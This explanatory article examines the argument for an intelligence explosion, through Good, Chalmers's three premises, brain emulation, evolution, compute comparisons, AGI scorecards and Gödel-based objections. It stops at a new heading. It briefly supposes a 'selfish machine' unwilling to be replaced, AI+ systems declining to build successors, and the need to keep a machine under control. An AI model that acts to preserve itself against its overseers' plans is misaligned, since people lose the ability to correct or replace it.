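# Whether humans can build smarter AI, and whether a chain of ever smarter systems would follow

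## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do the mental work people do, such as understanding language, proving theorems, writing programs and planning. Since the early 1960s, when programmers had only just got computers to play draughts and prove elementary theorems, some writers have argued that such machines could eventually build their own successors. Designing machines is itself mental work, so a machine that outdid people at every kind of mental work could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one again. Writers call this process an intelligence explosion, or sometimes the singularity. Whether it is possible, and whether it is plausible, depends on several separate claims that both supporters and critics tend to conflate.

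### Five claims

1. Engineers can build AI that is better than today's.
2. AI can match human cognitive functions, performing as well as capable people across the whole range of mental work and not in one task only.
3. AI can exceed human performance across that range.
4. The improvement continues over many generations, each system smarter than the last.
5. The improvement speeds up because AI does the building.

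One can accept any of these claims and still reject the next. For example, a translation program that makes fewer errors than today's would count as better AI, but engineers could keep making such improvements for a century without building a system that can do everything a capable person can.

Building human-level AI need not lead to smarter AI either. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gives the example of brain emulation, a computer simulation of a brain close enough to reproduce its behaviour. Past a certain point, improving an emulation only makes it a more faithful copy of a human brain, and no smarter than the human. Engineers with only this technique would reach human level and stay there, though Chalmers adds that fast emulations working in large numbers might well help them find another technique.

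Even if engineers get past human level, the chain could end with the first system that does, because intelligence has a ceiling not far above the best human minds or because nobody wants to build the next one. A long chain of improving systems would not necessarily accelerate either. Human engineers might do all the work at a steady pace. Progress could also stay steady with AI doing all the work, if each improvement is harder to find than the last and the builders' growing skill only just makes up for the added difficulty.

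Chalmers points out that accelerating speed and growing intelligence are logically independent. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a pure speed explosion in 1985. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of designers' work, and the designers are human-level AI systems running on the computers they design. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed has passed every finite value. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, but the early doublings do not depend on reaching it. None of this requires any system to become more intelligent except in the sense of being faster.

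The order of the list is not strict. A system well below human level overall might still be good enough at the relevant work to help produce a better one, and the process could start there. Chalmers allows for this in principle, though in 2010 he did not think it obvious that such systems would exist.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) similarly divided the popular scenario of a takeover by superhuman AI into five assumptions, and argued that none of them rests on evidence. That verdict is too quick for the whole list above, because the evidence differs in kind and strength from claim to claim.

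### The ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its best-known form in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

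In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. The human baby took billions of years to evolve, but only about a million of those years involved human forms. He therefore reasoned that whoever could build the lizard could probably build the baby, at many times the expense, and then "the baby Newton" for a small percentage more. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good saw that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. He also admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

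Good guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978, and in his 1965 paper he thought it more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century. Both dates passed without one, which suggests that he underestimated how hard such a machine would be to build. This does not affect his argument that an ultraintelligent machine would lead to smarter successors.

That inference has a gap of its own, however. It follows from the definition that the machine is a better designer than any person, but a chain of successors requires that the machine can design something better than itself. Chalmers supplies the missing step. Suppose that people designed the first machine more intelligent than they are. As the better designer, it can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed it, it can design a machine more intelligent than itself.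 The same reasoning then applies to the new machine. The argument assumes that a "better designer" is one who can reach more intelligent designs. But a designer can also be better by being quicker or cheaper, and a machine with only that advantage could produce thousands of copies of itself without ever designing a machine more intelligent than itself.

Chalmers, in a reply to commentators also titled *The Singularity*, describes a parallel argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley used to test the form of Good's. Define a superteacher as someone whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Teaching teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone will believe this conclusion. Chalmers thinks the argument fails because we may not know how to produce a superteacher,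 and because a teacher who is 10 percent better need not produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching, especially once they reach the limits of the human brain. AI design may well be free of that particular limit, but this would have to be established separately because it doesn't follow from Good's definition.

### The argument in three premises

Chalmers restated the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He uses "AI" narrowly, to mean artificial intelligence at least equal to that of an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

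| Premise | Name | Time clause | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| There will be AI | Equivalence | "Before long": within centuries | People can in principle emulate a brain; evolution produced intelligence without foresight |
| If there is AI, there will be AI+ | Extension | "Soon after": within decades | Engineers will reach AI by an extendible method, one they can improve to get smarter systems |
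| If there is AI+, there will be AI++ | Amplification | "Soon after": within decades | Good's argument, together with a "proportionality thesis" that smarter systems are correspondingly better at designing smart systems |

These premises imply that there will be AI++ "before too long", which Chalmers takes to mean within centuries, give or take a century. The inference is valid, so the whole dispute is about the premises.

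Chalmers left the time clauses loose on purpose. Advocates had been naming dates such as 2021 and 2030, several of them by extrapolating the growth of computer hardware. Chalmers distrusted that method because he thought the main obstacle was software. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades, by about 2040. Still, the clauses cannot be dropped altogether. The economist Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, because rising average IQ scores (about three points a decade) and cultural development will eventually bring intelligence to any level. Chalmers replied that three points a decade adds only 90 points in 300 years, which might reach AI+ levels but is nowhere near the distance from mouse to human.

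Each premise also includes the qualifier "absent defeaters". Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising a capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational. People may lose interest in building such systems or prevent one another from building them, and AI+ systems, like Good's selfish machine, may decline to create successors. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely to stop the process.

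Listeners to early versions of the argument complained that this clause makes it trivial, because any claim holds unless something stops it from holding. The complaint would be fair if "defeater" meant anything that prevents superintelligence, but the term covers only things that stop an existing capacity from being used. If human designers are not clever enough to build AI+, that is not a defeater, and the extension premise is false. The distinction is not always clear. Chalmers concedes that a lack of resources could count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity never existed.

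The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". He held that if the reasoning were right, it would follow that the singularity already exists. He argued that superintelligent beings would create vast numbers of simulated worlds, so we are probably living in one, and that our creators would probably destroy us before we came to threaten them. Chalmers disputes parts of this, as he expects that most simulations would run with nobody watching. His main reply is that destruction by one's creators is a catastrophe and therefore a defeater, and the argument's conclusion applies only when there are no defeaters.

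### What "smarter" can mean

All three premises compare systems by intelligence, which assumes a scale of intelligence. The same early listeners objected that Chalmers never said what the scale measures. Some later commentators, including Prinz, doubted that general intelligence is a sound concept.

One possible answer is that intelligence is a single general quantity. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the factor behind this correlation *g*, for general intelligence. It is somewhat like physical fitness. Athletes have different strengths, but people who are good at one sport are usually above average at others, so "fitter" has a rough meaning. Some researchers regard *g* as a statistical artefact, though. Even if it is real, the correlation holds among humans, who share one basic design, and may not extend to machines, just as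 a crane can lift more than any athlete but cannot jump.

The philosophy paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* instead treats intelligence as a profile of abilities. It defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve a broad range of goals in a broad range of environments, and argues that nobody can reduce this to one number without making arbitrary choices. On this account, AI is likely to be superhuman in some domains and subhuman in others, and even within one domain it is likely to mix insight with errors that few humans would make. Two systems may then have no overall ranking, because each is better at something. Whether AI has reached human level would depend on its weakest important abilities, so a system could remain below human level for a long time while far exceeding humans in arithmetic or programming.

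Chalmers replies by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". He says it holds for any measurable capacity G that meets two conditions: people can create systems with more G than they have themselves, and an increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with G. His example is programming ability.

G(x) is the amount of the capacity in a system x, and G′(x) is the highest G of any system that x can create. Humans are AI₀, the first system to surpass them is AI₁, and δ is the ratio G(AI₁)/G(AI₀), which is greater than 1. Humans could create AI₁, so G′(AI₀) is at least G(AI₁). AI₁ has δ times the human G, so by the second condition G′(AI₁) is at least δ × G′(AI₀), and therefore at least δ × G(AI₁). This means AI₁ can create a successor with at least δ times its own G. Repeating the step gives at least δⁿ times the human value after n generations.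 If each system is 10 percent better than its maker, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations; if each is twice as good, it takes 7. The conditions need to hold only for that many generations to produce the increase.

More programming ability (G) is of limited interest in itself, so Chalmers adds a second capacity, H, that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. He requires that a large enough increase in G always bring some increase in H. He later weakens this requirement, so that G need only bring the ability to create systems with more H.

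This answers the charge that the argument has no content until somebody defines intelligence, along with some related objections. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that human concerns will distort any measure humans devise. Chalmers answers that such a measure at least captures something humans care about. Other commentators said that real intelligence requires understanding, or a body, or a culture. Chalmers replies that one can replace "intelligence" with "understanding" throughout the argument, and give the AI a body and a society if it needs them.

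The reply does not provide a capacity known to meet the conditions. Whether one exists is a question of fact, and the choice of units makes it harder to answer. Chalmers notes that for any measure on which the argument succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. A rising score therefore shows little until it is tied to differences in ability that people recognise as large. It is also unclear how far other abilities would rise with G. Successive systems might keep getting better at programming but improve very little at settling social problems or running a hospital.

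### How developers make current systems

In 2010 Chalmers listed four routes to human-level AI: emulating a brain, evolving programs by variation and selection, writing the program directly, and machine learning, in which engineers write a learning procedure and the system learns from experience. He doubted only that direct programming would succeed. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, and they broadly resemble what Good had in mind. In the abstract of the 1965 paper, Good expected "vast artificial neural circuitry". In 1962 he thought that people would train such a machine like a baby, by demonstration and positive and negative reinforcement.

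The circuitry is a neural network, which consists of a very long list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a fixed recipe of arithmetic that turns an input into an output. Developers choose the recipe, but training sets the parameters, which start out random.

Training a language model begins with pretraining. The network receives a stretch of text, most of it written by humans, and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts all the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The network learns grammar and chemistry without being taught either directly, because capturing both helps it predict a chemistry textbook. The resulting model can continue almost any text roughly as its human authors might have.

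Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model on its own attempts. The model tries a task, something scores the attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores can come from human raters, or from a second model trained to predict their preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. The model may make many attempts at one problem, and the successful ones shape its parameters even if no human has written such a solution.

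All of this takes compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system. Developers measure it in single arithmetic operations (FLOP). By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Running the finished model also takes compute, and developers can use more of it by letting the model reason longer or by running many copies at once.

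More compute generally makes a model more capable, and so do better methods. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little training compute a given capability requires. If last year's methods needed 10²⁵ operations to reach some level of capability and this year's need half as many, efficiency has doubled. The two gains multiply, so a developer who doubles both compute and efficiency gets a model that would have taken four times the original compute under the old methods.

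"Designing a better machine" therefore means something different now from what it suggested in 1965. Researchers look for better training methods, test them in small experiments, prepare data and tasks, and then train a new model with a large amount of compute. They find out what the model can do after training it, rather than specifying its abilities in advance. An AI system can contribute to most of this work, because much of it is writing code and interpreting results. However good its suggestions are, the experiments still need chips and the training run still takes time.

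## The case that engineers can match human cognition

Chalmers supports his first premise, that there will be human-level AI, with one argument from brain emulation and one from human evolution. Progress in machine learning since 2010 supports a third argument, because one general training method has produced a series of abilities that no engineer programmed in.

### Emulating a brain

The emulation argument has three premises. The first is that the human brain is a machine, meaning a complex system whose parts interact according to laws. The second is that people will before long be able to emulate this machine. The third is that if they emulate it, there will be AI.

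The first premise fits what biologists know about every other organ. Someone who rejects it must believe that something nonphysical acts on the brain, or that the brain depends on processes engineers can't reproduce. Chalmers is somewhat sympathetic to the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in a way an emulation would miss. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone. This leaves open whether the emulation would be conscious or understand anything. Philosophers who think they can prove that no computer could match the mind deny one of the three premises, but most doubts about emulation are more practical.

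The second premise is the weakest. Chalmers supports it by arguing that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as one likes, so simulating all the brain's smallest processes would emulate the brain. This shows at most that emulation is possible in principle. Nobody could simulate a brain atom by atom in practice, so a real emulation would have to leave out most of the physics, and nobody knows how much it can safely leave out.

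The computing power needed to simulate a brain depends heavily on how much detail each simulated neuron must have. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) compares several ways of simulating a neuron. A very simple model takes about 1,000 operations per second. A model that reproduces the neuron's electrical behaviour realistically takes 1.2 million, and one that also divides the neuron into many compartments takes 1,000 to 10,000 times more than that. A brain of about 10¹¹ neurons would therefore need about 10¹⁴ operations per second with the simple model and 10²⁰ to 10²¹ with the most detailed one.

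Even with faster computers, engineers would need to know which neurons connect to which, and how strongly, and they can only learn that by measuring a brain. They would also have to store the result. The connection strengths in a large brain simulation run by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich would have filled 10,000 terabytes. He did not have that much memory, so his program regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step.

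The premise may well be true within the centuries that Chalmers allows. But the argument is much better evidence that human-level AI is possible than that anyone is close to building it. In 2010 Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists thought it was too optimistic to forecast emulation within a few decades.

### What human evolution shows

The second argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec drew a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible long before people managed it.

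Shulman and Bostrom point out that this can mean two things. One is that engineers could rerun evolution on a computer, breeding programs until some are intelligent. The other is that designing intelligence must be fairly tractable, whichever method engineers use.

Rerunning evolution would take an enormous amount of compute. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that all the animals alive at one time have about 10²⁵ neurons between them, and that nervous systems have existed for something under a billion years. To simulate a billion years of this in one year, with 1,000 operations per second for each neuron, a computer would need to perform 10³⁷ operations per second. Their full range, which allows for simpler and more detailed neuron models, is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, though the least computationally demanding models they mention would put the lower end nearer 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed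 10¹⁶. If speeds kept growing tenfold every 6.7 years, as they had in the preceding years, they would reach only about 10³¹ after a century.

Engineers would not have to repeat everything evolution did. Most natural selection had nothing to do with intelligence. Much of it acted on metabolism or the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. An engineer could skip all this, but Shulman and Bostrom found no good way to estimate how much work this would save. It might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. They doubt that this version of the argument succeeds.

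The other version needs no such calculation, but it assumes that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, which raises the observation-selection problem. Intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or it might take such luck that only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ produces it. In either case, anyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where intelligence evolved. Humans therefore do not seem able to tell which case is theirs from the bare fact that they evolved.

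Whether this is right depends on how one should reason from one's own existence, which is disputed. Under one rule, the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly drawn from all observers of some kind, such as evolved intelligent beings. A second rule, the self-indication assumption, adds that they should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference between the self-sampling and self-indication rules with a coin toss. God creates ten people in numbered rooms if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Someone finds that she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling rule alone, she should think heads 100 times as likely as tails, because everyone is in those rooms after heads but only one person in a hundred is after tails. If she also applies the self-indication rule, she starts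 out thinking tails 100 times as likely, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Her room number then favors heads by the same factor, so the odds are even.

Applied to evolution, the self-indication rule multiplies the odds that intelligence is easy to evolve, rather than hard, by 10¹⁰⁰⁰. That would settle the question, which is suspicious given how little evidence it rests on. The same rule implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must be certain that we live in one. People who find this unacceptable are left with the self-sampling rule, under which our existence is no evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve. They need other evidence that would look different if it were hard.

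Other species provide some evidence that intelligence isn't exceedingly hard to evolve. Intelligent observers will always find that each step towards intelligence happened among their own ancestors, but they won't necessarily find that it happened again elsewhere. Octopuses evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use independently of humans, since our last common ancestor was a tiny wormlike animal that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. Getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's abilities therefore can't be exceedingly hard, unless the common ancestor already had some rare feature that made it easier. This evidence doesn't extend to human intelligence, which evolved only once, perhaps because the first species to reach it crowds out the others.

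The timing of evolution gives a little more evidence. A step is hard if it would be expected to take longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing *n* hard steps in a time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ. Among planets that complete all of them within a habitable period *T*, the share that have finished by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. Earth took about 4.5 billion of perhaps 5.6 billion habitable years. About a fifth of successful planets would finish that early if there were seven hard steps, but fewer than one in a billion would if there were a hundred. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and on this model very likely no more than one of them fell in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated.

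But the formula does not depend on how hard each step was, so the timing is evidence only about the number of hard steps. A single step could still have been so improbable that the argument fails. The physicist Brandon Carter even used the timing to argue that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason to expect that the typical time intelligence takes to evolve would be close to the lifetime of a habitable planet. If it were much shorter, humans would not have appeared so late, so he concluded that it is probably much longer.

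Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication rule, the evidence gives perhaps moderate support to the premise that evolution can produce intelligence without extreme luck. Even if that premise is true, human engineers may be unable to do the same, so confidence that they can has to rest on evidence from outside biology.

### Comparing the compute

One relevant factor is how much computing power engineers can now afford. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith tried to estimate how many operations per second would be enough to do everything a brain does. He consulted more than 30 experts.

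He gave most weight to an estimate of the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which suggested 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. As a check, he took the computation used by existing programs that roughly reproduce the work of part of the brain, such as the visual cortex, and scaled it up to the whole brain. He also set an upper limit based on the brain's energy consumption and the minimum energy that computation physically requires. He concluded that 10¹⁵ operations per second is more likely than not to be enough, and that the chance of needing more than 10²¹ is below 10 percent. He warned that neuroscientists have no consensus on the question and that his interviewees may have leaned towards low figures.

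Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ operations per second performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025.

| Assumed operations per second for the brain | Total over 30 years | GPT-4's training compute, relative to that total | Grok 4's training compute, relative to that total |
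|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | 2,000 times | 50,000 times |
| 10¹⁵ (central estimate) | 10²⁴ | 20 times | 500 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | one fifth | 5 times |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1/50,000 | 1/2,000 |

On most of these assumptions, developers already use more compute in one training run than a human brain uses during childhood and education. Scale is therefore not an obvious barrier to human-level AI, though it could be one if the brain's compute is near the top of Carlsmith's range.

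The comparison is much less informative about the method. On the central estimate, training GPT-4 took twenty times as much compute as a brain uses in thirty years, yet GPT-4 still could not do many things a thirty-year-old can. One reason may be that the brain learns far more efficiently. Another is that the lifetime total leaves out what evolution built into the brain before birth. The brain estimate also covers only running a system, and Carlsmith notes that training one usually takes far more compute. One image classifier, for example, used about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ to train. He says repeatedly that his numbers assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

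Still, compute can partly replace knowledge of how to write the software. As Carlsmith puts it, training turns compute and data into software that people wouldn't otherwise know how to make. The argument from learning depends on how much of that knowledge compute can replace.

### Learning one function after another

The argument from learning also runs in steps:

1. General training methods have produced many human cognitive functions without engineers designing a mechanism for each one.
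2. The same methods, or moderate improvements on them, can produce the remaining functions if they have suitable data, a way to score the results and enough compute.
3. Developers will be able to supply these things.

If all three are true, developers will eventually be able to produce every cognitive function that people have. The first is hard to dispute. Nobody wrote rules of grammar or chemistry into a language model, for instance. The second is the weakest, because it extrapolates from the functions that training has produced to the ones it hasn't, and there may be a reason it hasn't produced them. AI researchers have extrapolated too far before. Chalmers describes how the pioneers of direct programming, artificial evolution and machine learning made optimistic predictions, often reasonable ones at the time, and were followed by disappointment. He thought this record should lower people's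 confidence, although on balance he still favoured the view that AI will eventually be possible.

One method's record does not settle which cognitive functions it can reach, so it helps to examine the functions individually. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to do this. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of functions comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by analysing which test results tend to go together. Each of ten domains counts for 10 points, and a score of 100 would be AGI.

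| Domain | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding documents, composing, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, inferring what others know | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images in mind | 2 | 4 |
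| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and without inventing it | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

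Seven of the ten domains improved in about two years. The largest gain was in on-the-spot reasoning, the ability to solve new problems without relying on a learned routine. GPT-4 scored zero on it, so a critic in 2023 could have cited it as something that training on text would never produce. In 2025, GPT-5 earned full marks for deduction, planning and keeping track of what other people know. It earned half marks for induction and none for adaptation, which the test measures by having the system sort cards by an unstated rule that it must infer from being told "right" or "wrong".

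Scores in the other three domains did not improve. Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. A typical test is whether the system can recall the ending of a draft novel that the user showed it the day before. A person remembers this without trying, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so it loses anything it learns in a conversation unless other software saves it. In retrieval, both models were fluent but lost every point for accuracy because they often made things up. For example, a system asked how Napoleon won his South African campaign should answer that he never fought there. The speed scores were low mainly because many of the tests involve images or sound, which GPT-4 could not handle and GPT-5 handled slowly.

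GPT-5 also had gaps in the domains where it improved. It could transcribe speech as well as the test required but scored zero for rhythm and musical judgement. It could recognise and produce many images but failed at visual reasoning, such as telling which flat shape folds into a given cube.

These scores depend on how the domains are weighted and combined. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted every domain equally and acknowledge that other weightings would be reasonable. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding the domain scores because strength in one domain can then make up for the complete absence of another. Multiplying the scores instead would give GPT-5 a zero. Hendrycks and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They say that a system with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend looking at the whole profile of scores.

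A harder problem is whether tests made for people measure the same thing in machines, which *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) treats as an open question. People struggle to repeat a long string of digits because they can keep only a few items in mind. A language model has the whole string in its input, so its perfect score may show little about the ability the test was designed to measure. The list of functions is also incomplete. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory domains of the underlying theory. They did so on purpose, to measure the mind rather than the body, but a system with 100 points might still be unable to do a nurse's or a plumber's job.

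### Which gaps remain in 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the full exercise for a newer model. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposed an alternative, comparing AI systems with a sample of human adults on ten cognitive faculties. A system would then have a place in the human range for each faculty, for example above the median in reasoning but below it in attention. Google's post about the proposal, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, launched a competition to design tests for five of the faculties, so some of the tests still had to be built. Evidence about the 2026 models therefore comes from narrower tests.

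The best evidence on vision comes from Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026), in *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*. They first gave six models from 2024 and earlier an adapted version of a standard adult IQ test. Most scored at or above the 98th percentile of humans for verbal comprehension and working memory. For reasoning about images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached the 10th percentile and the other five models scored below the 1st.

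The researchers then wrote harder tests and gave them to successive Google and OpenAI models, up to Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. One test presented the same equations as balanced scales, once described in words and once shown in pictures. The models nearly mastered the version in words, but their scores on the picture version rose much more slowly. They improved least at identifying the essential part missing from a picture. These harder tests have no human norms, so they show which abilities lag behind the others but not how far each is from human level.

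How this result affects the argument from learning depends on its cause. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suspect that current designs cannot form an integrated picture of a scene, which would mean that more data and compute may not help. They also allow that the models may have seen too little suitable visual material in training. In that case, the second step of the argument survives, and developers need more of that material. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

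Long-term memory was the largest gap in the 2025 profile, and developers already have ways to work around it. They can give a model a very long context, which is the text it can use at any moment, or let it save notes and search them later. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they only look like general ability. Long contexts take a lot of computation, and in their view will not be enough for work that needs days or weeks of accumulated experience. Searching notes can retrieve a stored fact, but it does not give a system the familiarity with a job that a person gains by doing it for a year.

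By the behavioural standard that Chalmers uses, however, a workaround that performs as well as memory is as good as memory. People also rely on notebooks and filing systems. It is then an empirical question whether a system with good notes can get better at an unfamiliar job over several months, as a capable new employee does, and a test that ends within a few hours cannot answer it. Adaptation, factual accuracy and visual reasoning also have no later score on the scale that Hendrycks and colleagues use, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 43 points newer models have gained.

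## Arguments that machines cannot match human cognition

The remaining gaps in AI systems may close with more work, but several philosophers and scientists have argued that there is a limit no machine can pass. They mean their arguments to cover anything engineers might build, unlike critics of a single method such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that language models can reach human level. If one of these arguments succeeded, Chalmers's first premise would be false, and any chain of successors would have to start from systems that permanently lack some human ability.

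### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a theorem about formal systems. A formal system consists of starting assumptions, called axioms, and exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system that can do simple arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a statement G that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved G, it could also check that proof by arithmetic and so prove that G is provable. That is the denial of G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

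The philosopher J. R. Lucas (1961) used this theorem in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has a finite number of built-in assumptions and kinds of operation, so one can write them all down as the axioms and rules of a formal system. Whatever the machine can produce as true is then a theorem of that system. The machine cannot produce the system's own statement G as true, but a person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that it is. Lucas concluded that for every machine, there is something a mind can do that the machine can't.

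Engineers could add the machine's Gödel sentence, G, to its axioms, but this creates a new machine with a new G. A machine that added such sentences automatically would do so by a definite rule, and the system that includes this rule has a G as well. Alan Turing had objected that a person who outdoes a machine in this way outdoes only that one machine, and that people get plenty of answers wrong too. Lucas replied that he was claiming only that minds are different from machines, not superior to them, and that one ability machines lack is enough to show this.

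The weak step, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1960, is the claim that a person can see that G is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that G is true *if* the system is consistent, and a computer can prove this conditional as well as a person can. To assert G itself, the person must also know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem states that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. People may have good reasons to trust a small system that somebody has written down, but the system here supposedly describes the person's own mind. It might contain billions of rules, and nobody could look through them and see that they never lead to a contradiction.

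It isn't obvious that human reasoning is consistent, either. Lucas reports that Putnam also suggested people are inconsistent machines, to which the theorem does not apply. Lucas answers that people withdraw a contradiction when they notice it, so their inconsistencies are like occasional malfunctions. But he also notes that naive set theory, which was deeply embedded in common sense, turned out to be inconsistent, and he admits that the same could conceivably happen to arithmetic. He thinks people may still assert their own consistency on informal grounds, because thought would be impossible if they did not assume it. That may be a good reason to assume consistency, but it does not show that people are consistent. A machine that argued informally, as language models do, could make the same assumption about itself, with the same risk of being wrong.

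A reply in the same journal, *Minds, Machines and Godel* (1962), called Lucas's argument "a kind of logical conjuring-trick". The same trick works on Lucas. He cannot consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", because he would contradict himself by asserting it. Everyone else can see that the sentence is true, but this doesn't show that Lucas's mind works on different principles from theirs.

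The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). If mathematicians reasoned by an algorithm that they could know to be sound, meaning that it yields only truths, they could also know that its statement G is true, even though the algorithm cannot produce G. This is a contradiction, so they must use no algorithm, an unsound one, or one that they cannot know to be sound. Penrose found the last two options implausible. He concluded that the brain relies on physical processes that no computer can simulate, and suggested that they involve quantum effects. But nobody could check the soundness of an algorithm produced by evolution and experience. Engineers cannot check the soundness of even the neural networks they train themselves.

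Even if Lucas is right in spite of these replies, he may have proved only a narrow limit on machines. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, a sound argument would refute the view that people could build a machine with the same cognitive abilities as humans. That is true in the strictest sense, since the machine would lack the ability to assert its own statement G, but this ability has no evident use in designing AI. Lucas accepted that people could build a machine to reproduce any particular piece of mind-like behaviour, and even to outdo human minds at it. He also allowed that a sufficiently complex construction might begin to have a mind of its own and get Gödel's question right. He would then no longer call it a machine, but that would make little difference to the engineers who built it. Penrose's version leaves a larger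 obstacle, because engineers would have to find the unknown physics and build devices that use it.

### Skill without rules

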